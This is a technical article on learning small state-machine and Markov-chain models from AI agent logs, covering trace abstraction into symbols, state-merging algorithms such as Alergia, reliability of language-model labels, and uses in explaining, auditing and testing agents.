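# Learned State-Machine Models of AI Agent Behaviour: Explanation, Auditing and Guided Testing

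## What a learned behavioural model of an AI agent is

A learned behavioural model of an AI agent is a small state machine that an algorithm builds from records of the agent's past runs. Each state stands for a recurring situation in a run. Arrows between states show what happened next, and a number on each arrow shows how often it happened. Most current work concerns language models that call tools to carry out tasks such as fixing a bug in a code repository or changing an airline booking. One such task can take hundreds of steps, and few people will read a thousand logs of that length. The machines are short by comparison. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) reports one machine for each of twelve public collections of agent logs, and the machines had between 7 and 43 states.

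### Agents, harnesses and traces

In this field, an *agent* is a language model or another learned policy (a rule that picks an action in each situation) that acts in steps. It issues a command or calls a tool, then uses the result to pick the next step. Anthropic's developer guide *Building effective agents* describes agents as typically just language models "using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop". For example, a coding agent searches the repository for the faulty function, edits it, runs the tests, and uses the results to choose the next edit.

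A language model needs other software to run commands. This software, called the *harness*, supplies the prompts, offers the tools, sets the permissions and feeds each result back to the model. The agent's *environment* consists of the files, test suites, websites and customers it deals with. Anthropic's testing guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model working together. A state machine learned from an agent's logs also describes the two together.

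A *trace* is the ordered record of one run: the actions, the resulting observations and, where known, the outcome. In an example from Anthropic, a booking agent's last message says that a flight is booked, but whether the run succeeded depends on whether the reservation exists in the database. A model learned from traces whose success labels came from closing messages would overstate how often the agent succeeds. Runs of the same agent on the same task also differ, so the learner needs many traces.

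Raw traces are too detailed to compare directly. Two edits to the same file rarely change the same characters, and a machine with one state per distinct edit would be as large as the logs. A *trace abstraction* therefore maps each log entry to one of a small, fixed set of *symbols*, such as EDIT for every change to a file.

### State machines and Markov chains

A *finite-state machine* is always in exactly one of a finite number of states, and each incoming symbol moves it to a next state. For example, a coin moves a turnstile from locked to unlocked, and a push moves it back. *Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?* (Koohestani, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the textbook definition, a tuple $(Q, \Sigma, \delta, q_0, F)$, where $Q$ is the set of states, $\Sigma$ is the set of symbols, $\delta$ gives the next state for each pair of state and symbol, $q_0$ is the start state, and $F$ is the set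 of states in which the machine may stop. Cho and colleagues relax this definition for agent logs. Their machines may stop in any state, and some pairs of state and symbol have no next state because no retained step in the logs supplies one.

A *Markov chain* is a state machine in which each arrow has a probability of being taken. The probabilities on the arrows out of a state sum to 1, and they depend only on that state, not on how the machine reached it.

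Take a coding agent with three symbols, SEARCH, EDIT and TEST, whose runs end when the tests pass or when the agent gives up. Three of its traces read:

- Run A: SEARCH, EDIT, TEST, passed.
- Run B: SEARCH, EDIT, TEST, EDIT, TEST, EDIT, TEST, EDIT, TEST, passed.
- Run C: SEARCH, EDIT, TEST, EDIT, TEST, EDIT, TEST, EDIT, TEST, EDIT, TEST, gave up.

To learn the chain, we count how often each state follows another. SEARCH led to EDIT every time, and EDIT led to TEST every time, so both arrows get probability 1. TEST occurred ten times. It led to a pass twice, back to EDIT seven times, and to the agent giving up once, so those arrows get probabilities 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1.

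The machine can be drawn as three circles, SEARCH, EDIT and TEST, with an arrow from SEARCH to EDIT and another from EDIT to TEST. Three arrows leave TEST. One returns to EDIT (probability 0.7), one goes to a box marked "passed" (0.2), and one goes to a box marked "gave up" (0.1). The two boxes are called absorbing states because no arrows leave them.

The chance that a run ever passes can be calculated from the probabilities in the drawing. A run can pass at its first TEST, or return to EDIT and pass at its second, and so on, so the chance is $0.2 + 0.7 \times 0.2 + 0.7^2 \times 0.2 + \dots = 0.2/0.3$, or about 67%. On average a run visits TEST $1/0.3 \approx 3.3$ times. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Tran-Truong and Le, 2026) treats agent runs in this way. It puts the moves between intermediate states in a matrix $Q$ (not the set of states above) and the exits to success and failure in two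 vectors, and it gets the expected number of visits to each state from $N = (I-Q)^{-1}$. For the coding agent, the row of $N$ for runs starting at SEARCH gives 1 visit to SEARCH and about 3.3 each to EDIT and TEST. Multiplying the expected number of visits to TEST by the 0.2 chance of passing on each visit gives the same 67%.

That last figure matches the pass rate in the logs, where two runs out of three passed. The chain is more useful for questions that the pass rate can't answer, such as how often the agent would succeed if the harness allowed only three TEST steps per run. The chain predicts $0.2 + 0.14 + 0.098$, or about 44%, with no new runs. In the logs, only Run A passed within three tests, which is 33%. The two figures differ because the chain pools all ten visits to TEST and treats them alike. Pooling makes good use of scarce data unless the agent's later edits are better or worse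 than its early ones, in which case it is a mistake. Ten TEST steps are far too few to tell. By comparison, the collections that Cho and colleagues used hold between 184 and 8,337 traces.

A state machine can represent such a difference by having more than one state for the same symbol, such as a "first TEST" and a "later TEST", each with its own probabilities. Cho's group gives every symbol exactly one state, while the method in *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) can split a symbol into several states when what follows the symbol depends on what came before it.

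### One chain for agent and environment together

The 0.7 on the arrow back to EDIT reflects both the agent's persistence and how often the tests fail. In each TEST step, the test suite returns a result and the agent then reacts. Eight of the ten results were failures, and after those eight the agent edited again seven times and gave up once. The 0.7 is therefore the failure rate of 0.8 multiplied by the agent's persistence rate of 7/8.

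Work on *policy graphs*, which are graphs of an agent's behaviour drawn from observations of it, writes the two parts separately. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024), in *Intention-aware policy graphs*, use $P(a \mid s)$ for the chance that the agent chooses action $a$ in situation $s$, and $P(s' \mid a, s)$ for the chance that the environment then moves to situation $s'$. An agent model contains only the choices. The post *Realizability for Finite State Reactive Agents* studies models of this kind, machines that turn a history of observations into a history of actions. An environment model contains only the responses. A joint model contains both, and a Markov chain learned from logs is a joint model:

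$$P(s' \mid s) = \sum_a P(a \mid s)\, P(s' \mid a, s).$$

If the logs record only which situation followed which, nobody can recover the two factors from the sum. Koohestani and colleagues make the same point using automata theory. They describe the agent and environment as a closed loop that, as a whole, produces one probability distribution over traces.

A change in either the agent or its environment can therefore change the chain. If the coding agent moves to an easier repository, where half of all test runs pass, and reacts to the results as before, the arrows out of TEST become 0.5, 0.44 and 0.06, and the share of runs that end in a pass rises from 67% to 89%. If the repository stays the same but the agent gets a language model that never gives up, the arrows become 0.2, 0.8 and 0, and every run in the chain eventually passes, even though the edits are no better. Better edits and easier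 tests both raise the pass rate per test, so a shift in the chain is evidence that something changed, but finding out what changed requires holding either the agent or the environment fixed, for instance by running two language models in the same harness on the same tasks.

Cho and colleagues used data from tau2-bench, a customer-service benchmark on which four language models had attempted identical tasks. They built one machine from the traces of all four, found that it could follow every step of each model's traces, and concluded that tools, tasks and prompts shape the structure more than the language model does. That result alone is weak evidence, because a machine built from all four models' traces already contains the arrows that each model commonly uses. Their cross-model figures are better evidence. A machine built from one model's traces could follow, on average, 96% to 99% of the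 steps in another's, depending on the task suite.

The four models share the same set of arrows, but their probabilities differ, and these can greatly change how the agent behaves. Swapping the 0.7 and the 0.1 in the coding example leaves the arrows unchanged, but the agent then gives up after most failures and only 22% of runs pass.

Where some part of the environment has no known probabilities, such as a tool whose behaviour nobody has measured, Koohestani and colleagues replace the Markov chain with a *Markov decision process*, which leaves that part without probabilities and assigns them to the rest. They also prove that, if the abstraction keeps the distinctions that matter for control, a finite machine can capture an agent's possible traces exactly when the harness puts a fixed bound on everything the agent can carry from step to step. An agent that can write unlimited notes and reread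 any of them has no such bound, so a finite machine can only approximate its behaviour or cover runs up to some maximum length.

### What the model is easily confused with

Many harnesses already contain a state machine designed by a developer. Anthropic calls systems of this type workflows, in which code fixes the path in advance, and distinguishes them from agents, which direct their own steps. If a workflow's diagram has no arrow from SEARCH to TEST, the software will not make that move. In a learned state machine, a missing arrow means only that the move was absent from the logs or too rare to include, so the agent may still make it.

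A model of the environment, by contrast, predicts what would follow if someone took a given action, including actions that this agent never takes. PreAct, a 2026 system for agents that operate a computer, builds finite-state models of the environment to speed up repeated tasks. The coding agent's chain cannot predict what would happen if the agent ran the tests before its first edit, because the agent never did so.

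The chain describes patterns in the agent's logged behaviour, not the inner workings of its neural network. Each state groups moments in the logs after which similar things tended to happen, and the similarity may come from the network, the harness or the repository. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues' algorithm detects differences in what happens next, which the environment can also cause, although they write of inferring latent states of the agent's decision-making. Tran-Truong and Le are more cautious and do not intend their chain to recover every hidden state of the agent or environment. Working from outside means the method needs no access to the network, and Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues designed theirs for opaque agents, using partial observations of actions and situations. But two networks with quite different internal workings yield the same chain if they act alike.

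Finally, a learned model differs from a summary of a single trace. Someone who reads a summary of Run C learns that the agent failed five times and gave up, but cannot tell whether this is typical. In the chain, one TEST in ten is followed by giving up. But the chain omits which file the agent edited and which error came back, so an engineer who wants to repair Run C needs to read its trace.

### Three uses

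Explaining an agent's behaviour means describing how it usually goes about a task and which steps tend to precede success. The coding agent usually searches once, then alternates edits and tests until the tests pass or it gives up.

Auditing means looking for what the agent does repeatedly across many runs and where it gets stuck. Auditors look in particular for *failure loops*, which are repeated sequences of steps that bring the agent no closer to its goal. The cycle between EDIT and TEST is a loop, but we can't tell from the drawing alone whether it is a failure loop, since Run B went round it three times and passed, while Run C went round it four times and did not pass.

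*Model-guided exploration* uses the model to choose which test to run, or which action to try, next. In the example, the estimate for giving up is based on a single event, so a tester might collect more long runs. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues name all three uses, but they demonstrated only explanation and a form of guidance, in which a model learned from one agent's runs is used to steer a weaker agent.

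### Where the idea comes from

The oldest field that these models draw on is *grammatical inference*, the study of how to recover the rules of a formal language from examples. E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that, in general, a learner that sees only positive examples, meaning valid strings, cannot be sure of ever settling on the right rules. Agent logs are positive examples in this sense, as Cho and colleagues note. They record what the agent did, in failed runs as well as successful ones, and never what it could not do. Cho and colleagues therefore aim to recover the observed pattern of steps and do not claim to have found the process that generated it.

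Software engineers adopted these methods to learn how programs behave. In *Mining Specifications*, Ammons, Bodik and Larus (2002) observed running programs and summarised their frequent patterns of interaction as state machines, which programmers could inspect and automatic tools could use to find bugs. They assumed that a working program is debugged well enough for its common behaviour to hint at the correct rules. The project's page, *Specification Mining*, compares this to taking a vote. The assumption does not carry over to agents. In the logs that Cho and colleagues took from SWE-agent, a coding agent, 84.3% of runs failed, so the most common behaviour among those runs would be a way of failing.

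A third line of research began in robotics and reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues trace policy graphs to work by Bradley Hayes and Julie Shah in 2017. In *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Topin and Veloso (2019) summarised a trained agent as a Markov chain over groups of similar situations, so that an explanation of one action could include what was likely to happen next.

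The algorithms are mostly decades old, but their application to language-model agents dates mainly from 2025 and 2026. In April 2026, Tran-Truong and Le said that the step from traces to chain was not new and credited two earlier systems, ProbGuard and TriCEGAR. Cho and colleagues think the algorithms work on agents because a harness offers only a limited set of tools. The logs in their twelve collections reduce to between 6 and 42 symbols, few enough that each state gathers many observations.

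## Turning raw agent logs into a small set of symbols

Algorithms that learn state machines count repeated events, but raw log entries seldom repeat exactly. A coding agent may test its work with `pytest tests/test_dates.py` in one step and `python -m pytest -x` in the next. Both are test runs, but a program that compares strings treats them as unrelated events. Outputs vary even more because they contain timestamps, file paths and line numbers. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues call this problem the *vocabulary gap*.

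A machine built from raw log entries could replay those logs but would fail at the first unfamiliar command in a new run. Abstraction can also go too far. If every step becomes STEP, the machine has a single looping state that can follow any run but shows nothing useful about the agent's behaviour. Between these extremes, the choice of symbols limits what the model can show, because a learning algorithm cannot recover differences that the symbols leave out.

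### One log, two sets of symbols

Suppose the logs for Runs B and C of the coding agent also contain error messages. In Run B, the first three tests fail with an import error, a type error and a wrong date, in that order, and the fourth passes. In Run C, all five tests fail with the same wrong date. With a single TEST symbol, both runs alternate between EDIT and TEST after the first search and look alike until Run B passes.

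Now split TEST into TEST_PASS, TEST_SAME_ERROR (the error matches the previous test's) and TEST_NEW_ERROR (it doesn't, or this is the first failure):

- Run B: SEARCH, EDIT, TEST_NEW_ERROR, EDIT, TEST_NEW_ERROR, EDIT, TEST_NEW_ERROR, EDIT, TEST_PASS.
- Run C: SEARCH, EDIT, TEST_NEW_ERROR, EDIT, TEST_SAME_ERROR, EDIT, TEST_SAME_ERROR, EDIT, TEST_SAME_ERROR, EDIT, TEST_SAME_ERROR, gave up.

The single loop between EDIT and TEST has become two loops, one for progress and one for stagnation. Of the four edits that followed a new error, two led to another new error, one to a pass and one to a repeated error. All three edits that followed a repeated error led to the same error again. If that pattern held over hundreds of runs, it would be good evidence of a failure loop.

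Even with better symbols, a machine with only one EDIT state keeps no record of the last error once the agent edits again. A chain learned from Runs A, B and C with the new symbols gives a 67% chance of eventually passing after a new error and a 50% chance after a repeated one, although no run in the logs passed after a repeated error. Representing this difference requires two EDIT states, one for each kind of error.

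The split also divides ten test steps among three symbols, leaving fewer examples of each, and it requires someone to define "same error". If the program compares full messages, a changed line number makes a repeated error look new, but if it compares only error types, two unrelated wrong values look like a repeat. Even a new error is only a hint of progress, since the last edit may have broken something else.

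### Four ways to get symbols

The method that takes the least work uses names the harness has already logged. Cho and colleagues check each message first for the name of a called tool, then for an action tag, then for a command in a code block. If nothing matches, the symbol records who produced the message and its content type. This gives 17 symbols on the airline tasks of tau2-bench. Because SWE-agent issues raw commands, Cho and colleagues sorted its log entries into seven groups, such as search, edit and execute, then added the message type, which gave 24 symbols.

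These rules run almost instantly and always give the same result on the same log. But someone has to study each log format first, and Cho and colleagues leave discovering the rules automatically to future work. A tool's name also reveals little if the tool does many jobs. For example, `bash` is one symbol in their SWE-smith collection, but an agent can use bash to search files, run tests or delete a directory. Because each rule uses only one message, the rules cannot produce TEST_SAME_ERROR, which depends on an earlier test.

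Rules can also include the outcome label in the symbols. In GUI-Odyssey, a collection of runs in which agents operate phones, the last symbol is COMPLETE or INCOMPLETE, which is the outcome label. A failure predictor scored an AUROC of 1.000 on these runs. AUROC is the chance that a predictor ranks a random failing run above a random passing one, and guessing gives 0.5. Cho's group recognised the result as trivial and left it out of their main failure-prediction results.

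Another approach starts from a safety requirement. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that warns when an agent is likely to become unsafe. In one example, a household agent must not leave the kitchen for too long while the stove is on. This requirement contains three yes-or-no *predicates*: whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether the time limit has passed. The three answers at each moment of a run form one symbol, so there are at most $2^3 = 8$ symbols, or $2^n$ for $n$ predicates. Domain experts define what counts as unsafe and rule out impossible moves, such as a crashed car going on to reach its destination.

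The code for this abstraction took about 200 lines of Python for household agents and 250 for self-driving cars. It is fast and repeatable, and an expert could easily add a predicate for "same error as last time". But the model leaves out anything that no predicate describes. The stove model would look the same if the agent always left a tap running. Wang and colleagues warn that their statistical guarantees do not cover errors caused by an inadequate abstraction. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues note that TriCEGAR, a related system, gets its predicates from decision trees built on the logs.

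TraceToChain, the method in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, clusters similar steps into groups. A *featurizer* first turns each step into a list of numbers. These can encode the tool type, an error code and whether the step is a retry, or they can come from a neural network that gives similar sentences similar numbers. Ward's method then starts with every step in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups that would increase the spread within groups the least. The program tries every number of groups in a preset range and keeps the one with the best silhouette score, which is high when steps lie close to their own group and far from the nearest other one. Each group becomes a symbol, such as "retry" or "plan", named after the group's dominant features.

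With the featurizer and settings fixed, the same set of logs always gives the same symbols. The expert's job is now to choose the features. If no feature records the error, clustering cannot separate a new error from a repeated one. Tran-Truong and Le accept that "no single mapping is canonical" and recommend reporting the featurizer and the number of groups with every estimate. They also test whether the finished chain fits the traces. So far their held-out evidence comes from synthetic traces whose features are clean with only slight noise, which makes them much easier to cluster than real logs.

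ATLAS gives the whole job to a language model. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues used it on a penetration-testing agent, which tries to break into a computer in order to expose its weaknesses. They ran the agent 20 times on each of 12 vulnerable machines, with up to 20 turns per run. The abstraction then has three stages:

1. The language model reads steps from all the runs together and proposes categories for actions and for outputs. An output category combines a value and a target, as in EXPLOITABLE_FILE.
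2. The model receives the full list of categories and merges those that mean the same thing.
3. The model reads each run in full and gives every step one action category and one output category from the merged list. If the reply is badly formatted, the software asks again.

For example, the command `sudo -l` lists the commands a user may run with administrator rights. If the output shows that the user may run any command, the pipeline turns it into the symbol EXPLOITABLE_SUDO. The pipeline also stores the most common commands in each action category, so a reader can trace a symbol back to what the agent typed.

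Because the symbols include results and the language model sees the whole run, ATLAS could produce a symbol like TEST_SAME_ERROR without anyone writing a rule for it. But the model has to read every step twice, first to propose categories and then to assign them. Lopez-Miguel's group say that proposing categories takes a powerful model but that smaller ones can assign them, so adding later traces takes fairly little compute. A second run of the pipeline might propose different categories, and the group do not report trying one.

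| Method | Cost of labelling | Same symbols on a rerun? | Expert work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on tool names (Cho and colleagues) | Almost none | Yes | Rules for each log format |
| Yes-or-no predicates (Wang and colleagues) | Almost none | Yes | A safety requirement and 200–250 lines of code per domain |
| Clustering (*Measuring the Unmeasurable*) | Low, more with a neural featurizer | Yes, for the same logs and settings | Choice of features |
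| Language-model labels (Lopez-Miguel and colleagues) | Model calls covering every step, twice | Not guaranteed | Little before labelling, but the labels need checking |

### The risk that the labeller imposes a story

A label such as DISCOVERY or EXPLOITABLE is already an interpretation of a step. Language models are trained on many accounts of break-ins in which reconnaissance leads to a discovery and the discovery to an exploit, so a model may label the steps of a messy run to match that sequence.

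ATLAS is exposed to this in two ways. The labelling prompt contains the whole run, so the model might label an output as exploitable because the agent went on to exploit it. The state machine would then show exploitable findings leading to success partly because of how they were labelled. DeepSeek V4 Flash also both acted as the agent and labelled the runs, so it may miss the same clue in both roles. David, Mulian and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Feature Analysis*, also use language models to extract features from agent logs, but they never let an agent's own model analyse its runs. Hand-written rules reflect their author's view too, but anyone can read and rerun them.

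Comparisons with human labels give some reason to doubt a language model's labels. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026), a language model and a person labelled the same 56 steps. The model marked 22 as planning and 18 as reasoning, while the person marked 11 and 8. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.22 for planning and 0.14 for reasoning. These results are consistent with the model reading planning and reasoning into steps that lacked them, but with only one human annotator we can't be sure that the model was wrong.

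People also disagree with each other. When two people labelled the errors in failed runs for *AlphaDiana* (2026), their kappa was 0.47, and the language model's average kappa with them was 0.54. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher kappa of 0.82 between two models that labelled the same traces. This shows that the labels are consistent, but both models may make the same mistakes.

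*TraceML* (2026), which compares how people and agents develop machine-learning code, reports stronger checks. A human audit of 100 labels found 81% agreement, and merging six labels into three changed none of the findings. The finding that agents rarely diagnose problems depended most on the labels, but it also held on a measure that doesn't need them. Explicit error-fixing edits made up 11.1% of the steps by people and 1.5% of those by the coding agent Codex. Another option is to discard labels that fail a check. *BiasTrace* (2026), a study of biased reasoning, dropped two labels with a kappa below 0.3.

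David and colleagues use a set of features only if a decision tree built on it can tell good runs from bad ones in held-out data, with a macro-F1 (an accuracy score that weights both outcomes equally) of at least 0.6. This test would reject meaningless labels, but it would not reject labels written with knowledge of how the run ended, because those will predict the ending well.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues report no checks of this kind for ATLAS and have only planned their user studies. The machines helped a weaker agent, so the labels must contain some usable information. It would take little effort to relabel the runs with a different model, hide each run's ending from the labeller, or repeat the pipeline and compare the machines. A comparison with simple rules based on command names would also show how much the language model adds.

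### Coarser and finer symbols

Cho and colleagues tested whether their results depend on how finely they divide the log. Their coarsest setting records only who produced each message, and three finer settings add the type of content, the action or the tool. On SWE-agent, the coarsest setting produces 2 symbols and each finer one produces 18. *Replay fitness*, the average share of a trace's steps that the machine can follow, was 1.000 with 2 symbols and 0.999 with 18. The AUROC for predicting failure was 0.663 with 2 symbols and 0.659 with 18.

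Their conclusion that the structure is robust to the choice of symbols is stronger than the test supports. The three finer settings gave identical results on both collections reported in detail, so the test effectively compares only two settings there. High fitness is also expected, because fewer symbols make any run easier for the model to follow.

The prediction scores are more informative. The default setting matched or beat the coarsest on ten of the twelve collections. On GUI-Odyssey and the three tau2-bench suites, where the coarsest setting left three symbols or fewer, the default raised AUROC by 0.05 to 0.20. The tau2-bench gains show that knowing which tool the agent called improves prediction in customer service.

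None of the four settings records what a step achieved, so these tests don't show whether a split like TEST_NEW_ERROR would help. There are hints that it might. The group's main failure predictor adds the error rate at each state, which restores information that the symbols dropped. In a separate experiment, regrouping the symbols by how well they predicted success raised AUROC by an average of 0.044 over eight collections, and by 0.143 on the safety benchmark ATBench. This regrouping requires known outcomes, and the groups that best predict failure may not be the easiest for a person to read.

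### Reasoning steps as symbols

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that text can also be turned into symbols. *Modeling Hierarchical Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (Shahariar, Nazari and colleagues, 2025) sorts it into six states: setting up the problem, deducing, trying an auxiliary strategy, expressing uncertainty, backtracking and concluding. GPT-4o-mini labelled three open models' solutions to 30 competition mathematics problems and 50 science questions. Two raters reviewed a tenth of the labels, with a reported kappa of 0.89, but reviewing existing labels is an easier test than labelling the text from scratch.

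Some of the structure in these machines comes from the labelling scheme. The annotation rules forbid any step after a conclusion and any set-up in the middle, so neither could appear in the machines. Shahariar's group also observe that every model moves through the same six states, but the labeller had only those six to choose from. The transition probabilities are more informative because the scheme leaves most of them free to vary.

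The size of the labelled unit can also change which model has the longer reasoning chains. On the mathematics problems, gpt-oss-20b at medium effort averaged 216 steps and Phi-4-reasoning averaged 172 when each sentence was a step. When each paragraph was a step, the averages were 30.9 and 31.6 respectively.

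## Building a state machine from the symbols

Once each run is a sequence of symbols, a learning algorithm has to determine which moments in different runs count as the same situation. Cho et al. and Lopez-Miguel et al. both use *state merging*, which arranges the runs in a tree and then joins nodes until a small machine is left. Cho et al. join all nodes reached by the same symbol. Lopez-Miguel et al. use *Alergia*, an algorithm that Rafael Carrasco and José Oncina published in 1994. It joins two nodes only if the runs that reached them continued similarly.

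### The prefix tree

A prefix of a run is its first few symbols. A *prefix tree* has one node for each distinct prefix in the logs, so two runs share a path until their symbols differ. Each arrow is labelled with the number of runs that took it.

The tree for Runs A, B and C uses the original symbols plus PASSED and GAVE_UP for the endings. All three runs go from the root to SEARCH, EDIT and TEST. Run A then passes, while Runs B and C continue together through three more rounds of EDIT and TEST. After the fourth TEST, Run B passes, and Run C goes through a fifth round and gives up. The tree has 15 nodes, including the root.

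The tree accepts exactly the runs in the logs. It has no loops, so it cannot follow an ordinary run that passes at the second test. It also keeps growing as traces are added. In the SWE-agent collection, 82% of the runs follow a path that no other run takes. Merging the tree's states produces a model that can also describe new runs.

### One state per symbol

Cho and colleagues merge all the nodes that the same symbol leads to into one state and add up the counts on the arrows. In the example, the five TEST nodes become one state, and the combined counts give the same proportions as before, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The loop between EDIT and TEST appears because the merged nodes were at different depths of the tree.

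The machine has one state per symbol plus a start state, which makes six in the example. An arrow from one symbol to another means that the second came directly after the first at least once in the logs. Business process analysts call this a *directly-follows graph*, and Cho's group acknowledge that the construction is classical. The construction needs no tuning, gives the same result whatever the order of the traces, and took between 1 and 110 milliseconds on the collections they timed.

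The last step of their method removes any arrow that appears only once in the logs, unless it is the only way out of its state. This removes one-off digressions but, in the example, also the arrow from TEST to GAVE_UP, which only Run C took. The GAVE_UP state would remain, but no arrow would lead to it, and in a chain built from the remaining arrows every run would eventually pass. The filter is therefore best left off when looking for rare failures.

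Cho's group also calculate how many traces the method needs. Suppose the true graph has $r$ arrows and each appears in at least a share $p$ of runs. The chance that $N$ independent runs all miss a given arrow is at most $(1-p)^N$, which is no more than $e^{-pN}$. To see every arrow with probability $1-\delta$, it is therefore enough to have

$$N \ge \frac{1}{p}\ln\frac{r}{\delta}.$$

For SWE-agent, with 51 arrows, $p = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this gives about 693 traces, fewer than half of the 1,600 available for learning. The calculation requires each arrow to appear at least once, but the filter usually requires at least two appearances. With 20 runs, an arrow that occurs once in one run out of ten has a 12% chance of never appearing and a 39% chance of appearing at most once.

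### Alergia: merging by what happened next

Joining all the TEST nodes assumes that a test early in a run has the same prospects as a late one. Alergia checks such assumptions against the data before it merges. von Berg and Aichernig (2025), in *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning*, describe the general procedure, which in Alergia's case works as follows:

1. Accept the root of the prefix tree as the first state. The nodes one step away from it are the candidates.
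2. Compare a candidate with the accepted states that have the same symbol.
3. If the candidate is compatible with one of them, merge the two. If it is compatible with none, accept it as a new state.
4. Treat any new nodes one step away from the accepted states as candidates, and repeat until none are left.

One merge usually forces others. If two EDIT nodes become one state and a TEST follows each of them, the two TEST nodes must also merge, or the machine would have two possible next states for the same symbol. A single merge near the top of the tree can therefore fold a long branch into a loop.

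The comparison in step 2 uses counts from the prefix tree. Suppose $n_1$ runs continued from one node and $f_1$ of them produced a particular symbol next, while the other node has counts $n_2$ and $f_2$. Alergia treats the two frequencies as compatible if

$$\left|\frac{f_1}{n_1}-\frac{f_2}{n_2}\right| < \left(\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1}}+\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_2}}\right)\sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{2}{\alpha}}.$$

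The right-hand side comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how much an observed frequency is likely to differ from the true probability. This bound shrinks as the counts grow. The user chooses $\alpha$ (some papers write $\varepsilon$), and a smaller value widens the bound, so more nodes merge. Alergia applies the test to every possible next symbol, then to each pair of nodes that the same next symbol leads to, and so on down the tree. If any test fails, Alergia does not merge the original pair.

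For example, suppose the coding agent makes 30 new runs. In 20 it searches before its first edit, and in 10 it edits straight away. The test after that first edit passes in 14 of the 20 runs that began with a search and in 3 of the other 10. The frequencies are 0.7 and 0.3, so they differ by 0.4. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the bound is

$$\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{20}}+\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{10}}\right)\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 40} \approx 0.540 \times 1.358 \approx 0.73.$$

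The difference is below the bound, so the two EDIT nodes pass this test. If their later steps are compatible too, they merge into one state with a pass rate of 17 in 30, or 57%. The finished machine would then show no benefit from searching first.

Suppose there are ten times as many runs with the same frequencies, 140 out of 200 and 30 out of 100. The bound falls to about 0.23. The difference of 0.4 exceeds it, so the nodes stay separate and the machine has two EDIT states, one for edits that followed a search and one for edits that did not. At these frequencies, about 100 runs would be enough to keep the nodes separate.

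The bound is cautious. A standard exact test on the original 30 runs gives a p-value of about 0.06, which many researchers would consider a hint worth following up, but Alergia would need a difference nearly twice as large to keep the states separate. Because Alergia merges states when the evidence is thin, a merged state may mean only that there were too few data to show a difference.

### Learning from twenty traces

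Lopez-Miguel and colleagues learned each of their machines from 20 runs. A run passes through any node of the prefix tree at most once, so no node has more than 20 visits. AALpy, the open-source library they used, sets $\alpha$ to 0.05 by default. With that value and $n_1 = n_2 = 20$, the formula gives a bound of 0.61. Two nodes with the same symbol then stay separate only if, at those nodes or further down the tree, some next step is at least 61 percentage points more common after one than after the other.

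Less common situations are harder to distinguish. If three or fewer of the 20 runs reach a node, the bound is above 1 for every comparison. Two frequencies can't differ by more than 1, so the node will merge with any accepted state that has the same symbol. If three runs in 20 fell into a failure loop made up of ordinary symbols, the loop would get no states of its own, and its steps would be averaged into those of the successful runs.

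When every comparison passes, Alergia ends up with one state per symbol, like the simpler method. This happens with Runs A, B and C, where no node has more than three visits. Twenty runs may still be enough to separate two contexts if one kind of step nearly always leads to success in one and never does in the other. In a machine learned from so few traces, a split is fairly good evidence of a real difference, but a merge is weak evidence that two situations are alike.

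Von Berg and Aichernig found the same problem in an experiment with more data. They simulated a faulty car alarm that, 10% of the time, fails to detect someone closing the door of a locked car. The machine that Alergia learned from 200 traces of 10 to 20 steps each was one state short because the algorithm had merged states too aggressively. They call this a known problem when data are scarce.

They then stopped the algorithm from merging states that differed in whether the car was locked or whether the door was open. This improved the machine, but the algorithm still merged the faulty armed state with the corresponding state of a working alarm, which removed information about how to reproduce the fault. An analyst could give Alergia similar rules for an agent, such as never merging steps before the first repeated error with steps after it. The rule would keep those steps separate even where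 the counts are too small to establish that they differ.

### How much history each machine keeps

In a machine with one state per symbol, the current state is the last symbol, so earlier symbols cannot affect the predicted next step. A *bigram model*, a much older tool from language processing, also predicts from the last symbol alone, using counts of adjacent pairs. Cho and colleagues compared the two models on all twelve collections, and the two models' scores agreed to within 0.0009 bits. The score is the average of $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigned to the symbol that came next. Predicting a fair coin toss gives a score of one bit.

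The match follows from how the state machine is built, so it is not a finding about agents. But it conflicts with the paper's statement that two traces with the same symbols in a different order end in distinct states. They do so only if their last symbols differ. For example, SEARCH, EDIT, TEST and EDIT, SEARCH, TEST both end in the TEST state.

Knowing the last symbol still makes the next one much easier to predict. Averaged over five collections, prediction loss fell from 2.44 bits per step using overall symbol frequencies to 0.93 using the last symbol. The best model, which also used the last seven symbols, reached 0.73.

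How much a longer history helps predict the next symbol varies between agents. In the SWE-agent logs, the remaining uncertainty about the next symbol was 1.06 bits given the last symbol and 0.80 given the last two, a drop of about a quarter. In SWE-smith it fell only from 0.63 to 0.55. A third symbol reduced it very little further in either collection. For Mind2Web, a collection of web-browsing tasks, the estimate rose from 0.74 to 0.79 with the second symbol. Extra context cannot increase the true uncertainty, so the 500 traces there were probably too few for a reliable estimate.

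One way to keep more history is to have a state for every pair of consecutive symbols. SWE-agent's 24 symbols would give up to 576 such states, many with hardly any data. Alergia adds states only where the observed futures differ, and it can keep a distinction for much longer than two steps. If runs that began with a search continued to go better, Alergia could learn two separate loops of EDIT and TEST, and the machine would still reflect the opening search 50 steps later. A model that uses only the last two symbols would have lost that information.

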